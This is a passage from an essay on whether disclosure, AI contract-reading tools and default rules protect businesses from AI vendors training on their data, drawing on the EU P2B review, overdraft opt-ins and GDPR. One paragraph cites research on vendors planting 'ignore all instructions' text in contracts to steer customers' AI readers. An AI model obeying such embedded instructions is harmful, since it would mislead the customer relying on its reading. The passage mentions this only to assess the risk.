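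The contributor who objects to unexpected terms thinks Ben-Shahar and Schneider have mistaken a symptom for the underlying problem. The contributor calls disclosure "a fig leaf for not regulating" and argues that customers would be no better off if lawmakers removed it but left companies' powers intact. A company that makes thousands of sales can afford to have lawyers refine and often revise every clause, while no single customer gains enough from one purchase to study the result. More information doesn't change that imbalance. Ben-Shahar and Schneider say that lawmakers should decide which problems need a regulatory response and then look for one that works. The two sides are closer than the essay's tone suggests, since both would stop relying on disclosure, but the contributor is much more confident that something stronger should replace it.

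### Which arguments apply to organisations

Parts of the case against disclosure are weaker when the recipient is an organisation. Individuals may dislike making complicated decisions, but purchasing officers make them as part of their job. An organisation can also hire the expertise that a borrower lacks and divide the notices among several people. According to *Disclosure as Distribution*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider concede that disclosure can work where some recipients are fairly sophisticated, as in securities markets, and that less sophisticated people can then benefit too.

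The securities example suits large software customers better than small ones. Professional investors who read a company's accounts influence its share price, and everyone else buys at that price. Software customers are on separate plan tiers, so the benefit of one customer's reading spreads less easily to others.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also underestimate how much a disclosure law could help experts in this field. They argue that intermediaries, such as reviewers and advisers, do better than official notices and don't need disclosure laws to do their work. That is true of a restaurant critic, who can taste the food, but an adviser comparing software vendors can't see whether they train on customers' files and has to rely on what they publish.

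The accumulation problem, however, applies fully to organisations, especially small firms with many vendors. The two harms also occur regardless of who receives the notice. A legislature can consider a problem solved once it has passed a disclosure law, whether the law protects patients or accountants, and a court is unlikely to be more forgiving of a company that failed to read its contract than of a consumer who did the same.

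### A disclosure law written for businesses

The EU adopted the Platform-to-Business (P2B) Regulation in 2019, and it has applied since July 2020. It covers search engines and online platforms where businesses sell to consumers, such as Amazon's marketplace, Booking.com and Apple's App Store. It protects the traders, hotels and app developers who depend on these platforms. It doesn't cover services that businesses use only among themselves, so it would not apply to a product such as Jira. It is still a useful test, because small businesses on the platforms it covers face standard terms they can't negotiate.

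Most of its rules require platforms to explain themselves. Their terms must be in plain language, be available before a business signs up, and describe how the platform ranks sellers and what access they have to data. Other rules go beyond disclosure. A platform must give at least 15 days' notice before changing its terms, give reasons when it suspends an account and, unless it is small, run a free complaints system.

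The European Commission reviewed the law in September 2023. Its contractor interviewed 308 people, surveyed 1,068 business users in eight countries and read the terms of 300 platforms (*Commission Staff Working Document*, 2023). The table shows what the platforms had done after about two years.

| What the law requires | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Terms for business users, available before signing up | 100 of 290 platforms had none or did not make them available |
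| At least 15 days' notice of changes | About half the platforms said they gave it |
| The main factors in ranking | About a third listed them |
| Any favouring of the platform's own products | 6 of 300 mentioned it, 3 of them in full |
| Business users' access to data | 61% covered it, mostly in general terms |
| Two named mediators (larger platforms only) | 25 of 179 |
| Public reports on complaints (larger platforms only) | 19 of 179 |

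A platform that doesn't favour its own products has nothing to disclose, so the fourth row doesn't prove that 294 platforms broke the law. But some large platforms that regulators had already fined for favouring themselves also disclosed nothing. In the European Commission's *First preliminary review on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2023), the overall rating of how closely the terms matched the law's transparency rules was low for 123 of the 300 platforms, medium for 128 and relatively high for 49.

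Companies can interpret the same duty to report complaints very differently. For the year to July 2021, Google reported 3,263,776 complaints and Apple reported 12, evidently because Apple counted something much narrower. A business comparing the two figures would learn almost nothing about which company treats its users better. The Commission also suspected that some platforms were not complying. California does not define the "high-level summary" it requires from AI developers, so they have similar room to choose what they report.

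### What business users did with the information

Business users said in interviews that they rarely read the terms thoroughly, and in most cases only those with a problem looked at them at all. This is some of the most direct evidence on whether businesses read standard terms, though it relies on what they said and not on records of what they opened. The interviewers sought out businesses that had had trouble with a platform, which are the most likely to have read the terms, so traders in general probably read them even less.

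The terms were also hard to read. Every set that the reviewers analysed required at least 16 years of education, and half of the larger platforms spread the relevant clauses over several documents. Only 13% of business users disagreed that the terms were plain and intelligible, compared with more than 30% in surveys before the law. This is weak evidence that the terms became clearer, because people who rarely read a document are poorly placed to judge its clarity.

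Article 9, on access to data, is the part of the law closest to data-use terms. It requires platforms to describe what data business users can get, but not to say whether they train AI on that data. Many business users found the rules on how they could use customer data unclear, but the Commission concluded that the major problem was still lack of access to the data. A clearer clause would have told a hotel which guest records it could not see, without giving it access to them. In a survey, 56% of business users agreed that they knew how platforms collected and used their company's data, but that figure may be too high, since the NameDrop experiments showed that people overstate how much of a privacy policy they have read.

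Disclosure helped more where it answered a question that the business already had. Hotels and other travel businesses noticed that booking sites explained their rankings better, and a hotel can use that to improve its listing. App developers reported better explanations when platforms suspended their accounts, and a suspension gives a developer a strong reason to read them. A business has no similar prompt to read an AI vendor's terms when the vendor trains on its files.

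Few businesses knew about their new rights. In another survey for the Commission, 91% said either that they had no experience of the law's enforcement or that they had never heard of it. Because the survey combined these two answers, it doesn't show that 91% were unaware of the law, but the reviewers' own research also found low awareness. The Commission blamed low awareness and weak enforcement, and planned information campaigns and workshops.

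Ben-Shahar and Schneider would probably see this as another case of the accumulation problem. Before a trader can benefit from a notice, she has to learn that a law entitles her to it, and the campaign to tell her competes for the same attention as the notice itself. The Commission could fairly reply that the law was only three years old and had taken effect during the pandemic. The Commission's review can't settle the matter, because too few platforms had complied to show how traders would respond to full disclosure.

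### Regulators as readers

The reviewers did find that compliance was highest in countries where a public authority monitored platforms' terms and publicised the rules. When authorities in France, Italy and Ireland contacted platforms that seemed to be breaking the law, the platforms changed their terms or promised to. Where enforcement was left to the courts, little happened. Businesses feared retaliation from platforms they depended on, and the reviewers found court cases in only four countries.

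Authorities have since become more active. The law firm BDK Advokati's *P2B Regulation has teeth* reports that in November 2025 Italy's regulator ordered the marketplace Refurbed to change its terms, and that in January 2026 Booking.com amended its terms to meet a French deadline.

This suggests a more modest role for disclosure of data-use terms. An official who reads 300 contracts can find a missing clause that no individual trader would look for, but can only enforce what the law requires. If the law requires only that a vendor disclose whether it trains on customers' data, the vendor can comply by disclosing that it does and that customers cannot refuse.

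### The proposal to repeal the law

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to repeal P2B as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The argument for repeal is largely that newer laws on digital services and markets overlap with P2B, not that disclosure failed. The Commission's 2023 review had concluded that the rules could solve the problems if platforms applied them fully.

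Repealing P2B would also be legally awkward. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest platforms, relies on definitions in P2B, so legislators would have to renegotiate that act first (Göhsl 2026, *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*).

Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands oppose full repeal of the P2B Regulation. In their *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus*, they say that awareness of the law and complaints under it are both growing, and that the newer laws don't give small businesses the same protection. The Commission's proposal would keep the rules on suspensions, complaints and enforcement only until the end of 2032. The four governments want permanent protection, including advance notice of changed terms and the right to leave when terms change.

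The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026. According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, talks with the other EU institutions were to follow, so the repeal was not yet law. Article 9 has few defenders in this dispute. The four governments do not include the duty to explain access to data among the provisions they think businesses can't do without.

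## Shorter notices, warnings and AI tools that read terms

Defenders of disclosure can attribute unread terms to poor drafting, since lawyers write them for other lawyers and put the important clause many pages in. A short notice in plain words, or a warning beside the "Agree" button, might work better. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly on consumers. Another option is to leave the terms as they are and have an AI model read them.

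### Tests of simpler notices

Omri Ben-Shahar, who had already written a book against mandated disclosure, and Adam Chilton tested simpler privacy notices in a survey experiment, *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016). They tried the "best practice" formats that lawmakers and consumer groups recommend, and a warning label that listed only the practices people would least expect. They measured whether respondents understood the notice and how willing they were to disclose personal information. They concluded that none of the techniques informed people better or affected their behaviour, as quoted in a post by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, also titled *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016).

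Ben-Shahar had an obvious stake in this result. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, the two researchers sent colleagues a draft of the paper before collecting any data, because they feared readers would distrust a finding that matched their expectations. They presented the results 11 days later. This rules out adjusting the method to fit the result, though a critic could still say that they chose a test that notices were likely to fail. Survey respondents also have little at stake, whereas a finance manager choosing between two products has some reason to study a short notice.

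Other reviewers are less categorical. In *Improving consumer understanding of contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural research to public policy, sorted the usual techniques by the strength of the evidence for them. It listed summary tables, icons, shorter terms and simpler language under "mixed evidence", and put expandable summaries and letting customers make choices while they read under little or no evidence.

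In a more recent study, *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) tried harder to make people learn. They asked 293 parents of young children to decide whether a child could use a learning app. Every parent had to scroll through the same full privacy policy, presented in one of six randomly assigned designs. One was plain text. Others highlighted the key statements, explained them in simple language, or split the policy into pages that stayed on screen for at least five seconds. The last added seven illustrated slides that recapped the main points. The parents then took a six-question quiz and needed five correct answers to pass.

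The slides did best, with 41.7% of parents passing a short quiz at the first attempt, but no design beat plain text by a statistically significant margin. Only about 49 parents saw each design, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Even so, more than half the parents who saw the slides failed the quiz at the first attempt, minutes later.

Three of the designs made parents who failed review the material and try again, and two-thirds of them improved. A parent who failed twice could not consent. The other three designs let people consent whatever their score, and 97.3% of those who failed still consented. A vendor has little reason to adopt a sign-up page that turns away paying customers. An employer could give its staff a similar quiz before they sign up for a tool, although many would find it very annoying.

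### A warning box for surprising terms

In *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, Ayres and Schwartz (2014) point out that people who never read a contract still know a good deal about it. Car buyers, for example, know that the warranty runs out. They argue that the law should therefore leave alone the terms that customers already know about and concentrate on the ones that customers believe are better than they are, a mistake they call "term optimism".

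Sellers have an incentive to correct customers who expect worse terms than they would get, because those customers may not buy, but not customers who expect better terms, because they buy anyway. A vendor that never trains on its customers' data will therefore advertise the fact, while a vendor that does train gains nothing by correcting a customer who assumes otherwise.

Under the proposal, a large seller would regularly survey its customers about what they think the contract says. If most of them expect a term to be as it is, or worse, courts would enforce it even if the seller had buried it in the contract. If most expect something better, courts would normally enforce the term only if the seller had put it in a warning box with a standard government-issued border and the customer had separately accepted it. The box would list the most important terms first, and the seller would have to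 show by testing that most people who read it understand it. Rivals or consumer groups could submit their own surveys in case the seller had worded its questions to get favourable answers.

To show how this might work, Ayres and Schwartz asked 242 people in New Haven 25 questions about Facebook's terms. When respondents had to give a best guess, most were right or too pessimistic about the large majority of the terms. Four terms were clearly worse than most people thought, and two of those concerned data. One let apps see a user's list of friends even if the user had set it to "Only Me". The number of terms needing a warning depends on how the surveyor asks. It rose from five to eleven when Ayres and Schwartz also counted people who had the option of answering "I have no idea" and treated that answer as a problem. They present the survey as a demonstration, since 29% of the sample had attended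 law school.

For an imaginary vendor of project-planning software, a box about training might look like this:

> **WARNING: UNEXPECTED TERMS**
>
> Most customers who accepted similar contracts did not expect these terms:
>
> 1. We use the text your staff enter to train AI models that serve all our customers, including your competitors.
> 2. You cannot turn this off on your plan.
> 3. If you leave, we will delete your files, but our models will keep what they learned from them.
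>
> ☐ I agree to these unexpected terms.

This box is far better than a sentence about "service improvement" in a linked schedule, because an office manager could read it in fifteen seconds and would know what to ask the boss. The evidence that such boxes work is mixed. Ayres and Schwartz cite an unpublished experiment by Joshua Mitts on mobile-phone and credit-card contracts, in which a warning box improved understanding by nine to ten percent. A box with six warnings also made people less likely to choose the company that displayed it. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's label of least-expected practices had no such effect. Ayres and Schwartz claim only that the idea is plausible enough to deserve a serious test.

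The proposal has weaknesses when applied to training clauses. It relies on what customers expect, and expectations can worsen. If enough vendors train by default, most customers will eventually assume that every vendor does, and vendors can then move the clause from the box back to the small print, where it is fully enforceable. The duty to run surveys would also cover only sellers with more than 500 employees or more than $20 million in annual retail sales, which would leave out many of the specialised vendors whose customers compete with one another.

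Refusing to enforce surprise terms protects customers less well against training than against fees. A customer keeps its money if a court refuses to enforce a surprise charge, but by the time a court refuses to enforce a training clause, the vendor may already have trained the model. The vendor would lose its permission, but the customer would still have to discover the training and persuade a court to order a useful remedy, such as retraining without its data. The threat of losing permission might still deter a careful vendor from training on customers' data at all.

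The person who accepts a vendor's terms may be an employee on a free trial. Ayres and Schwartz wrote about consumers, who accept terms for themselves, so their warning scheme has no step that passes the warning on to the employer.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Some disclosure does work, and the best-known example is the letter grade in a restaurant window. Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for many years without making them show customers the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. A month later the county voted to require restaurants to display their hygiene grade on a standard card, and the rule took effect in January 1998.

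Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* combined the county's inspection records for 1996 to 1998 with sales-tax data for 13,544 restaurants and hospital admissions across California. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5% and, by Jin and Leslie's estimate, cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. The hospital estimate is the most doubtful of these figures, because Ho and colleagues disputed it in a 2019 reanalysis. The effect on revenue matters more here, since it shows that customers used the information.

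The table compares the conditions in Los Angeles with those of an organisation facing a training clause.

| | Restaurant grades | Training clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | A public inspector | The vendor describes its own practice |
| Form | One grade on a standard card | Paragraphs across several documents, often different for each plan |
| When the customer sees it | At the door, before choosing | Behind a link at sign-up, or in a notice years after the purchase |
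| Alternatives | Other restaurants nearby, and a new choice at every meal | Other products, but moving means exporting data and retraining staff |
| What customers want | Clean food | Some object to training, while others accept it for a better or cheaper product |

The first two differences are the easiest to fix. A regulator could define a few standard categories, such as "never trains on your data", and require vendors to display one, although someone would still have to check that the label was true. The third would take more work, because a training clause often reaches an organisation as an update to a product it already uses. A label at the point of sale wouldn't help customers who bought the product before the clause was added.

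A company choosing its first AI tool does have alternatives. AI Policy Log's *AI opt-out checker*, a free service that summarises vendors' own policy pages, covered 27 AI tools in early December 2026. It listed 15 as training by default, nine as not doing so, and three as depending on a setting. A new customer could use such a list to choose a tool, but for a company with ten years of records in one system, a competitor's better terms are often worth less than the cost of moving.

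Phillip Leslie warned against generalising from his own study. In an account by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), he says that one health insurance customer wants the cheapest plan and another wants the best care at any price, so a single grade for insurers would not mean the same thing to both. He also expected insurers to adapt their behaviour to whatever the grade measured. A grade for training on customers' data would have both problems. For example, a vendor might stop training and sell benchmarks built from that data instead.

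People can also read too much into a simple grade. Kang's *Effect of Information on Consumer Perception* found that New York restaurants with an A for hygiene also received higher ratings for food, decor and service, and that the letter mattered more than the underlying inspection score. This is only a correlation, and cleaner restaurants may simply be better run. Still, a buyer who sees an A for data use might well assume that the vendor's security is good too.

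### AI tools as readers

Bakos and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle is the effort of reading and understanding the terms, and the language of the terms adds to that effort. Benoliel and Becher (2019), in *The Duty to Read the Unreadable*, applied standard readability tests to the sign-up agreements of 500 popular American websites and found that, on average, they were about as hard to read as academic journal articles. A language model can take on this work, however tedious the text.

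*Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* (Arbel and Becher, 2022), written before ChatGPT existed, uses the term "smart readers" for language models that read and assess contracts, disclosures and privacy policies. Arbel (2022) lists four uses: simplifying a contract, tailoring the explanation to the reader, interpreting unclear terms, and comparing the contract with others on the market. For example, a small consultancy could use a model to learn that a clause permits training, that this matters because the consultancy stores its clients' documents, that "improve" probably covers AI features, and that two competing products exclude training altogether. Vendors have little reason to improve their terms because customers ignore them, and such tools could change that if they became common.

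How well AI tools that read terms work depends on their accuracy. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on finding 41 kinds of clause in 102 real commercial contracts. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of a model's findings that are right with the share of the right answers it finds, and 1 is a perfect score. The best model reached only 0.64, but the test was strict, because a model had to quote the whole passage that human annotators had marked. For someone who only wants to know whether a contract allows training, a more relevant figure is how often a model reported no clause when there was one, which was between 1% and 7% for the four leading commercial models. The models date from around mid-2025 and today's are considerably stronger, so the error rates are probably lower now.

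Even a 7% miss rate would be a great improvement on what most adopters do. The office manager in the earlier example had time for only ten of the 33 or so notices about AI training that arrived each month, whereas a model that missed 7% would bring about 31 of them to her attention. It would also be cheap. Liu and colleagues put the cost of running one leading model through their 4,128-question test at about $50, or a little over a cent per question. At that rate, a firm could ask ten questions about each of 100 vendors' contracts for about $12, instead of spending 130 hours or more reading them.

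Results on privacy policies vary by task. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the policies of ten popular apps. When the models checked whether a policy contained the disclosures that European data-protection law requires, they had F1 scores of 85% to 94%, compared with 48% for an older tool built for the purpose. The highest score came from a minimal prompt that didn't explain the law, which is encouraging for users who aren't lawyers.

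The models did much worse at finding contradictions within a policy. The researchers judged only 18 of the roughly 120 reported contradictions to be genuine, and the share ranged from 9% to 26% depending on the model and the instructions. Only three of the 18 turned up in more than one configuration, so a user who asked once would have missed most of them. The older tools found none, which makes the models the better choice despite their false alarms. The models' weakness here is important for adopters because a vendor might promise in one document not to share customer data and permit it in another.

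Models may also be good at judging what unclear contracts mean. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), researchers hid a term in each of three contract scenarios and asked people and language models to predict it. Lawyers were right nearly 60% of the time. Overall, the models were about twice as good as the human respondents, who also included law students and members of the public. But the experiment did not test whether models notice unusual terms, which is a different skill, and a reader who expects the usual clause may overlook a strange one.

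Models still need supervision on complex legal work. *Parthenon Law* (2026) reports that a system built on a Claude model completed legal assignments at an average cost of $0.81, against an estimated $4,399 for human lawyers, but describes its accuracy as that of a draft assistant. The human figure is based on assumed hours at $349 an hour, so the comparison is rough, but the system would still be much cheaper even if that figure were far too high. Without an AI draft, nobody would read most of the contracts in question.

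### How vendors and courts might respond

Vendors could adapt by writing text aimed at the customer's AI model. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) reports few known real cases and finds that the strongest model tested caught most attempts. Ordinary vagueness is probably the bigger problem. If a contract permits the vendor to use data "to improve our services", neither a person nor an AI tool can tell from those words whether the vendor trains a shared model. A good tool could recognise the ambiguity and draft a question to the vendor, but a poor one might reassure the customer that the vendor uses its data to make the product better.

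An AI tool that reads terms also comes from a vendor with data-use terms. An employee can safely paste publicly posted terms into a chatbot, but a negotiated contract may contain a promise of confidentiality. Law firms want to run open models on their own computers for this reason, which is partly why Liu and colleagues tested them. At the time, open models were less reliable than proprietary ones. The best open model had an F1 score of 0.54, and several wrongly reported no relevant clause in more than a fifth of the cases where one existed.

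Arbel and Becher's larger worry is that smart readers will lead judges and policymakers to scale back protections too early. Courts have sometimes softened the rule that binds buyers to terms they could have read, out of sympathy for someone facing a 50-page document. Judges may have less sympathy for a company that could have had the document summarised in seconds. Legislatures may likewise decide that they no longer need to regulate clauses that customers' software can find, even though finding a clause is not the customer's only problem.

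### Services that track changes

An organisation that understood its contracts when it signed them can quickly fall behind. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) describes AI providers' terms as vague in places and updated at random. Tracking services help by regularly checking the published terms and reporting changes.

Open Terms Archive published its account of the Claude change on 29 August 2025, almost four weeks before the new terms took effect. Wheeler also noted that the same revision added device location to the data the service collects automatically, which had little to do with the headlines about training. AI Policy Log emails subscribers when the wording on training, opt-outs or data retention changes for a tool they have selected.

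These services are cheap and useful, and more organisations should probably use them. Their main limit is coverage. Even if a firm's 100 services included all 27 tools in AI Policy Log's list, the firm would still have to watch the other 73 itself. A language model could compare each saved version of a contract with the next, which would remove most of the 50 hours a year that the earlier example allowed for the task. Trackers also rely on what vendors publish. AI Policy Log restates vendors' own pages and warns that consumer and business plans often differ, so a firm would still need to check its own contract and settings.

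### Which conditions cheap reading repairs

AI tools that read terms help most with understanding, one of the five conditions that disclosure depends on, at least where the vendor's terms are definite. They also help a disclosure reach the right person, because a tracker can alert the IT manager directly. But the employer has to set up these alerts in advance, and they can't easily cover terms that employees accept on personal accounts.

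An AI tool that reads terms can't correct a false or missing disclosure. When a privacy policy doesn't mention training, as many don't, the tool can flag the omission but can't check what happens on the vendor's servers. It might even mislead a busy manager who takes "the policy does not mention training" to mean that no training takes place.

AI tools that read terms could put more pressure on vendors. In the earlier break-even calculation, if these tools raised the share of customers who read the terms and leave from 0.2% to 20%, a training clause would pay for itself only if the data was worth more than $25 per remaining customer, instead of 20 cents. This may be the best reason for optimism about AI readers, but it depends on customers leaving. Many would instead opt out and stay, and a vendor that saw most of its customers switch off training might respond by offering the switch only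 on its most expensive plan.

Leaving is less attractive when competitors offer much the same terms. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) examined the terms of six generative AI services from a European consumer's perspective. It identified training on user data by default as a known problem, and found that all six services disclaimed any assurance of quality, even for paying customers. Business contracts often have better terms, but an organisation can't get them if no vendor offers them on a plan it can afford.

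AI tools that read terms do least to help customers refuse data use, because the vendor decides whether they can. A flawless AI reader would show an Atlassian Premium customer in a minute instead of an afternoon that it can't refuse the use of its metadata, but wouldn't give the customer any new choices.

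## Default rules and prohibitions in place of disclosure

Disclosure laws, and the tools that help customers read what vendors disclose, let vendors set the terms. A legislature can instead decide what happens to a customer's data, either in every case or unless the customer agrees to something else. That could protect customers that never open a notice, as long as the vendor can't override the rule with a clause in its standard terms or a button on its settings page.

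### Defaults, costly defaults and mandatory rules

The table shows three ways a legislature could write a rule aimed at stopping vendors from training shared models on business customers' files. It also shows how each would affect a ten-person consultancy that clicks "Agree" without reading the terms.

| Kind of rule | Possible wording | Effect for the consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Default rule | No training unless the contract permits it | None, if the vendor's standard terms permit training |
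| Default that is costly to change | No training unless a director of the customer signs a separate agreement | Protection until a director signs |
| Mandatory rule | No training | Protection whatever the contract permits |

A plain default rule is weak here because the vendor writes the contract and can opt out of the rule by adding one sentence. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2020), in *Rethinking Nudge*, observe that the design of default rules usually depends on how hard it is to opt out of them. They add that in consumer markets, businesses attach long standard terms to every sale and so "delete" the defaults that the law provides.

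The rule still has some effect when the contract is silent or vague. A vendor relying on the phrase "improve our services" would have to persuade a court that this phrase permits training, so careful vendors would write clearer clauses, which help only the customers who read them.

If a default is hard to leave, a vendor cannot override it through its standard terms alone. Lawyers call the legal requirements for leaving a default "altering rules", and the consultancy's protection depends on how demanding they are. A mandatory rule protects the consultancy most, but also stops it from trading its data for a lower price.

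### Why defaults persist

The case for costly defaults rests on the well-established finding that people tend to stay with whatever option applies if they do nothing. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) reviews the evidence. In one study of American employers that automatically enrolled new staff in a retirement plan, over 85% of those staff took part, nearly double the earlier rate. When telephone companies sold a repair plan for home wiring as an optional extra, 44% of customers bought it, compared with over 80% when the companies included it unless the customer declined.

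People may stay with a default because switching takes effort, because they don't know they can switch, because they put off a decision that looks difficult, or because they treat the default as advice. Willis cites a survey of employees who had stayed with their retirement plan's default. About 38% said they had never got around to choosing, 28% said they lacked information, 20% thought their employer endorsed the default and 19% didn't know they could change it. An office manager looking at a vendor's settings page could easily have all four reasons, and may also assume that changing the settings is someone else's job.

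Without these obstacles, a default loses most of its effect. In an experiment that Willis describes, people chose between two options, one marked as the default. Switching was free and obvious, they had to decide on the spot, and they had no reason to read the default as advice. The label made little or no difference to their choices. On a settings page, the vendor controls the obstacles, so it largely controls whether a default lasts.

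### How American banks undid a default

Before 2010, US banks usually let customers spend more than their accounts held and charged them a fee. The median fee in 2006 was $27, often for a purchase of about $20. In 2010, a federal rule began requiring banks to get a customer's agreement to overdraft coverage before charging for overdrafts at cash machines or on one-off debit-card purchases.

The regulators tried to make this default hold by requiring banks to explain the choice in a separate notice, get the customer's active agreement, confirm it afterwards and offer the same account terms to customers who declined. A rule about AI training is unlikely to give an office manager as much protection.

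Many customers agreed anyway. At the large banks that regulators examined, the holders of 15% of all accounts had agreed by the end of 2010, but 45% of the customers who overdrew most often had done so. By 2012 some of these banks were getting agreement on more than half of new accounts, and community banks reported agreement on 60% of all accounts. According to one industry estimate, banks' total overdraft revenue fell by less than 15%.

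Willis doesn't think that customers simply preferred the coverage. In a 2012 survey, over 75% of people who had recently overdrawn said they would rather have the payment declined than pay a $35 fee, and more than half of those who had paid a fee on a covered transaction didn't believe they had agreed to it. She traces the high rates to how the banks asked:

- They made new customers tick either "yes" or "no" when opening an account, so that refusing took as much effort as agreeing.
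- They put the question on the screen before online banking customers could reach their accounts, and asked again after a refusal. Almost half of those who agreed in one survey did so partly to stop the marketing.
- They described agreement as keeping what the customer already had. One bank employee explained that people "are scared of change".
- They let misunderstandings stand. In the same survey, 60% of those who agreed did so partly to avoid a fee for declined card payments that did not exist.

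The CFPB, the consumer-lending agency, alleged that about 66% of TCF National Bank's customers had agreed to overdraft coverage by mid-2014, more than triple the rate at other banks. It also alleged that the bank's chief executive had named his boat "Overdraft". The bank settled, agreeing to pay $25 million in restitution, according to the CFPB's *TCF National Bank*.

Willis concludes that such defaults usually need substantive regulation to support them. But if TCF's rate was more than triple that of other banks, fewer than a quarter of customers elsewhere had agreed, so the default held for most people. It failed mainly for the frequent overdrafters it was designed to protect, because they were worth the most to the banks.

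### When the vendor controls the settings page

According to Willis, a protective default is likely to fail when a firm opposes it, the firm has access to the customer, the choice is confusing, and customers are unsure what they want. All four conditions would usually hold for a vendor that wants training data. The vendor has better access to its customers than a bank does, because their staff log in every day.

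A law could allow business software vendors to train on a customer's data only if the customer turns a setting on. A vendor could still show each administrator a message such as "Keep your assistant up to date?", with a large button for "Yes" and a small link for "Not now". One "Yes" would turn the setting on, so the customer would have to refuse every time to keep it off. If an administrator accepts one prompt in twenty, and the vendor sends one a month, the chance that the customer has agreed within two years is 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71%.

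Organisations have some defences that bank customers lack. An IT department can set one policy and tell administrators to refuse requests to opt in. A single customer's data is also probably worth much less to a vendor than a frequent overdrafter was to a bank, so the vendor has little reason to telephone. But an on-screen prompt costs almost nothing to send, and HubSpot's promise to make future enrichment features opt-in still leaves HubSpot to design the request.

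In an article on internet tracking, Willis (2014) expects much the same problem with privacy defaults. A default that allows tracking would tend to last even when people dislike it, but one that forbids tracking would tend not to last.

A legislature could make the default harder to undo by requiring a signature from a named officer, limiting vendors to one request a year, or banning them from giving a worse product to customers who refuse. Willis discusses several measures of this kind but doubts that they would be enough. In the United States, constitutional protection for commercial speech limits how far regulators can control a firm's marketing. And altering rules strict enough to work would restrict choice so much that people could no longer easily leave the default, which is its main attraction.

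Sarin, another law professor, prefers timely alerts to the overdraft bans that Willis and others have proposed. A bank would text customers who were about to incur a fee, so they would get the information when they could use it and would not have to remember it. Alerts suit overdrafts better than AI training on customers' data, which has no single moment of harm. The nearest equivalent would be a message each time an employee uploads a file, which the employee would soon learn to dismiss and the employer might never see.

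### GDPR Article 28

European data-protection law already has a rule against vendors using personal data for their own purposes. Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a contract between the processor, here the vendor, and the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data. Under that contract, the processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions and must delete or return the data when the service ends. If the processor decides for itself what to use the data for, the law treats it as a controller for that use.

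Article 28 protects the people the data describes. A consultancy benefits indirectly, because the vendor may use client details only as the consultancy instructs. If the contract contains no instruction to train, the vendor may not train on those details, even if nobody at the consultancy has read the contract.

In December 2025 the French data-protection regulator, CNIL, applied the rule to Mobius Solutions, which had run personalised advertising campaigns for the music service Deezer. CNIL's *Data breach* (2025) explains that Mobius copied Deezer's user data to improve its own services, without being instructed to, and kept a copy covering more than 46 million users after the contract ended. Mobius argued that the copying was part of performing the contract, since Deezer could expect a better service. CNIL rejected this argument because no clause authorised that use, and fined Mobius €1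 million.

This is a useful precedent against the broad reading of "service improvement", but it has limits. Mobius had no clause to rely on, but many AI vendors have one. The fine also covered other breaches, and Deezer received none of it. CNIL learned of the case only because users' data had appeared on the dark web, and its decision came three years after Deezer reported the leak. A vendor that trains on customers' data without leaking it might never attract a regulator's attention.

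The contract can change the result. The parties cannot agree to let a processor ignore the controller's instructions, but the vendor usually drafts those instructions too. According to PPC Land, CNIL's 2022 guidance allows a processor to reuse personal data for its own purposes only if the controller explicitly authorises it, and makes the processor a controller for that reuse. A vendor will argue that a sentence in a clickwrap addendum counts as explicit authorisation, but that is open to dispute.

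A vendor that becomes a controller needs its own legal basis for training and must explain to people how it uses their data. In a decision described by JD Supra, CNIL criticised the advertising company Criteo for not telling people that it used their data to improve its technology through machine learning.

Venable's *Contracting for AI Model Training*, a law firm's negotiating guide, warns that a customer may also have to update its privacy policy when a vendor becomes a controller. Under some American state laws, the arrangement may count as a sale of personal data. A consultancy that accepted the vendor's addendum unread could therefore lose its protection and fail in its duties to its clients.

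The GDPR covers only personal data, and the EU's proposed Digital Omnibus may affect how that is defined. White reports that the member states want to keep the existing definition, add standards for replacing names with codes, and streamline the rules on AI training. The European Parliament's negotiations on the package have stalled over divisions within its largest group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an account by the Swedish employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv.

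### Health contracts in the United States

HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, sets a stricter limit for a narrower group. A hospital or insurer must have a contract with any vendor (a "business associate") that handles identifiable patient information for it. The vendor may use the information only as the contract allows, and the contract generally can't allow anything the hospital or insurer couldn't lawfully do itself, apart from a few exceptions such as the vendor's own administration.

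HIPAA would usually bar a vendor from training a general commercial product on identifiable records unless the patients authorised it. A hospital can't sign this protection away for its patients, so HIPAA is closer to a mandatory rule than Article 28 is. However, the contract can let the vendor remove identifiers to a legal standard, after which HIPAA no longer applies to the data. A clinic that signs the vendor's standard form without reading it may well have given this permission.

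The federal health department can fine business associates directly, but its cases have mostly concerned security failures, and patients can't sue under HIPAA. Even without fines, the law may influence vendors. Atlassian's exemption for HIPAA accounts, for example, applies whether or not anyone reads the terms.

### US government purchasing

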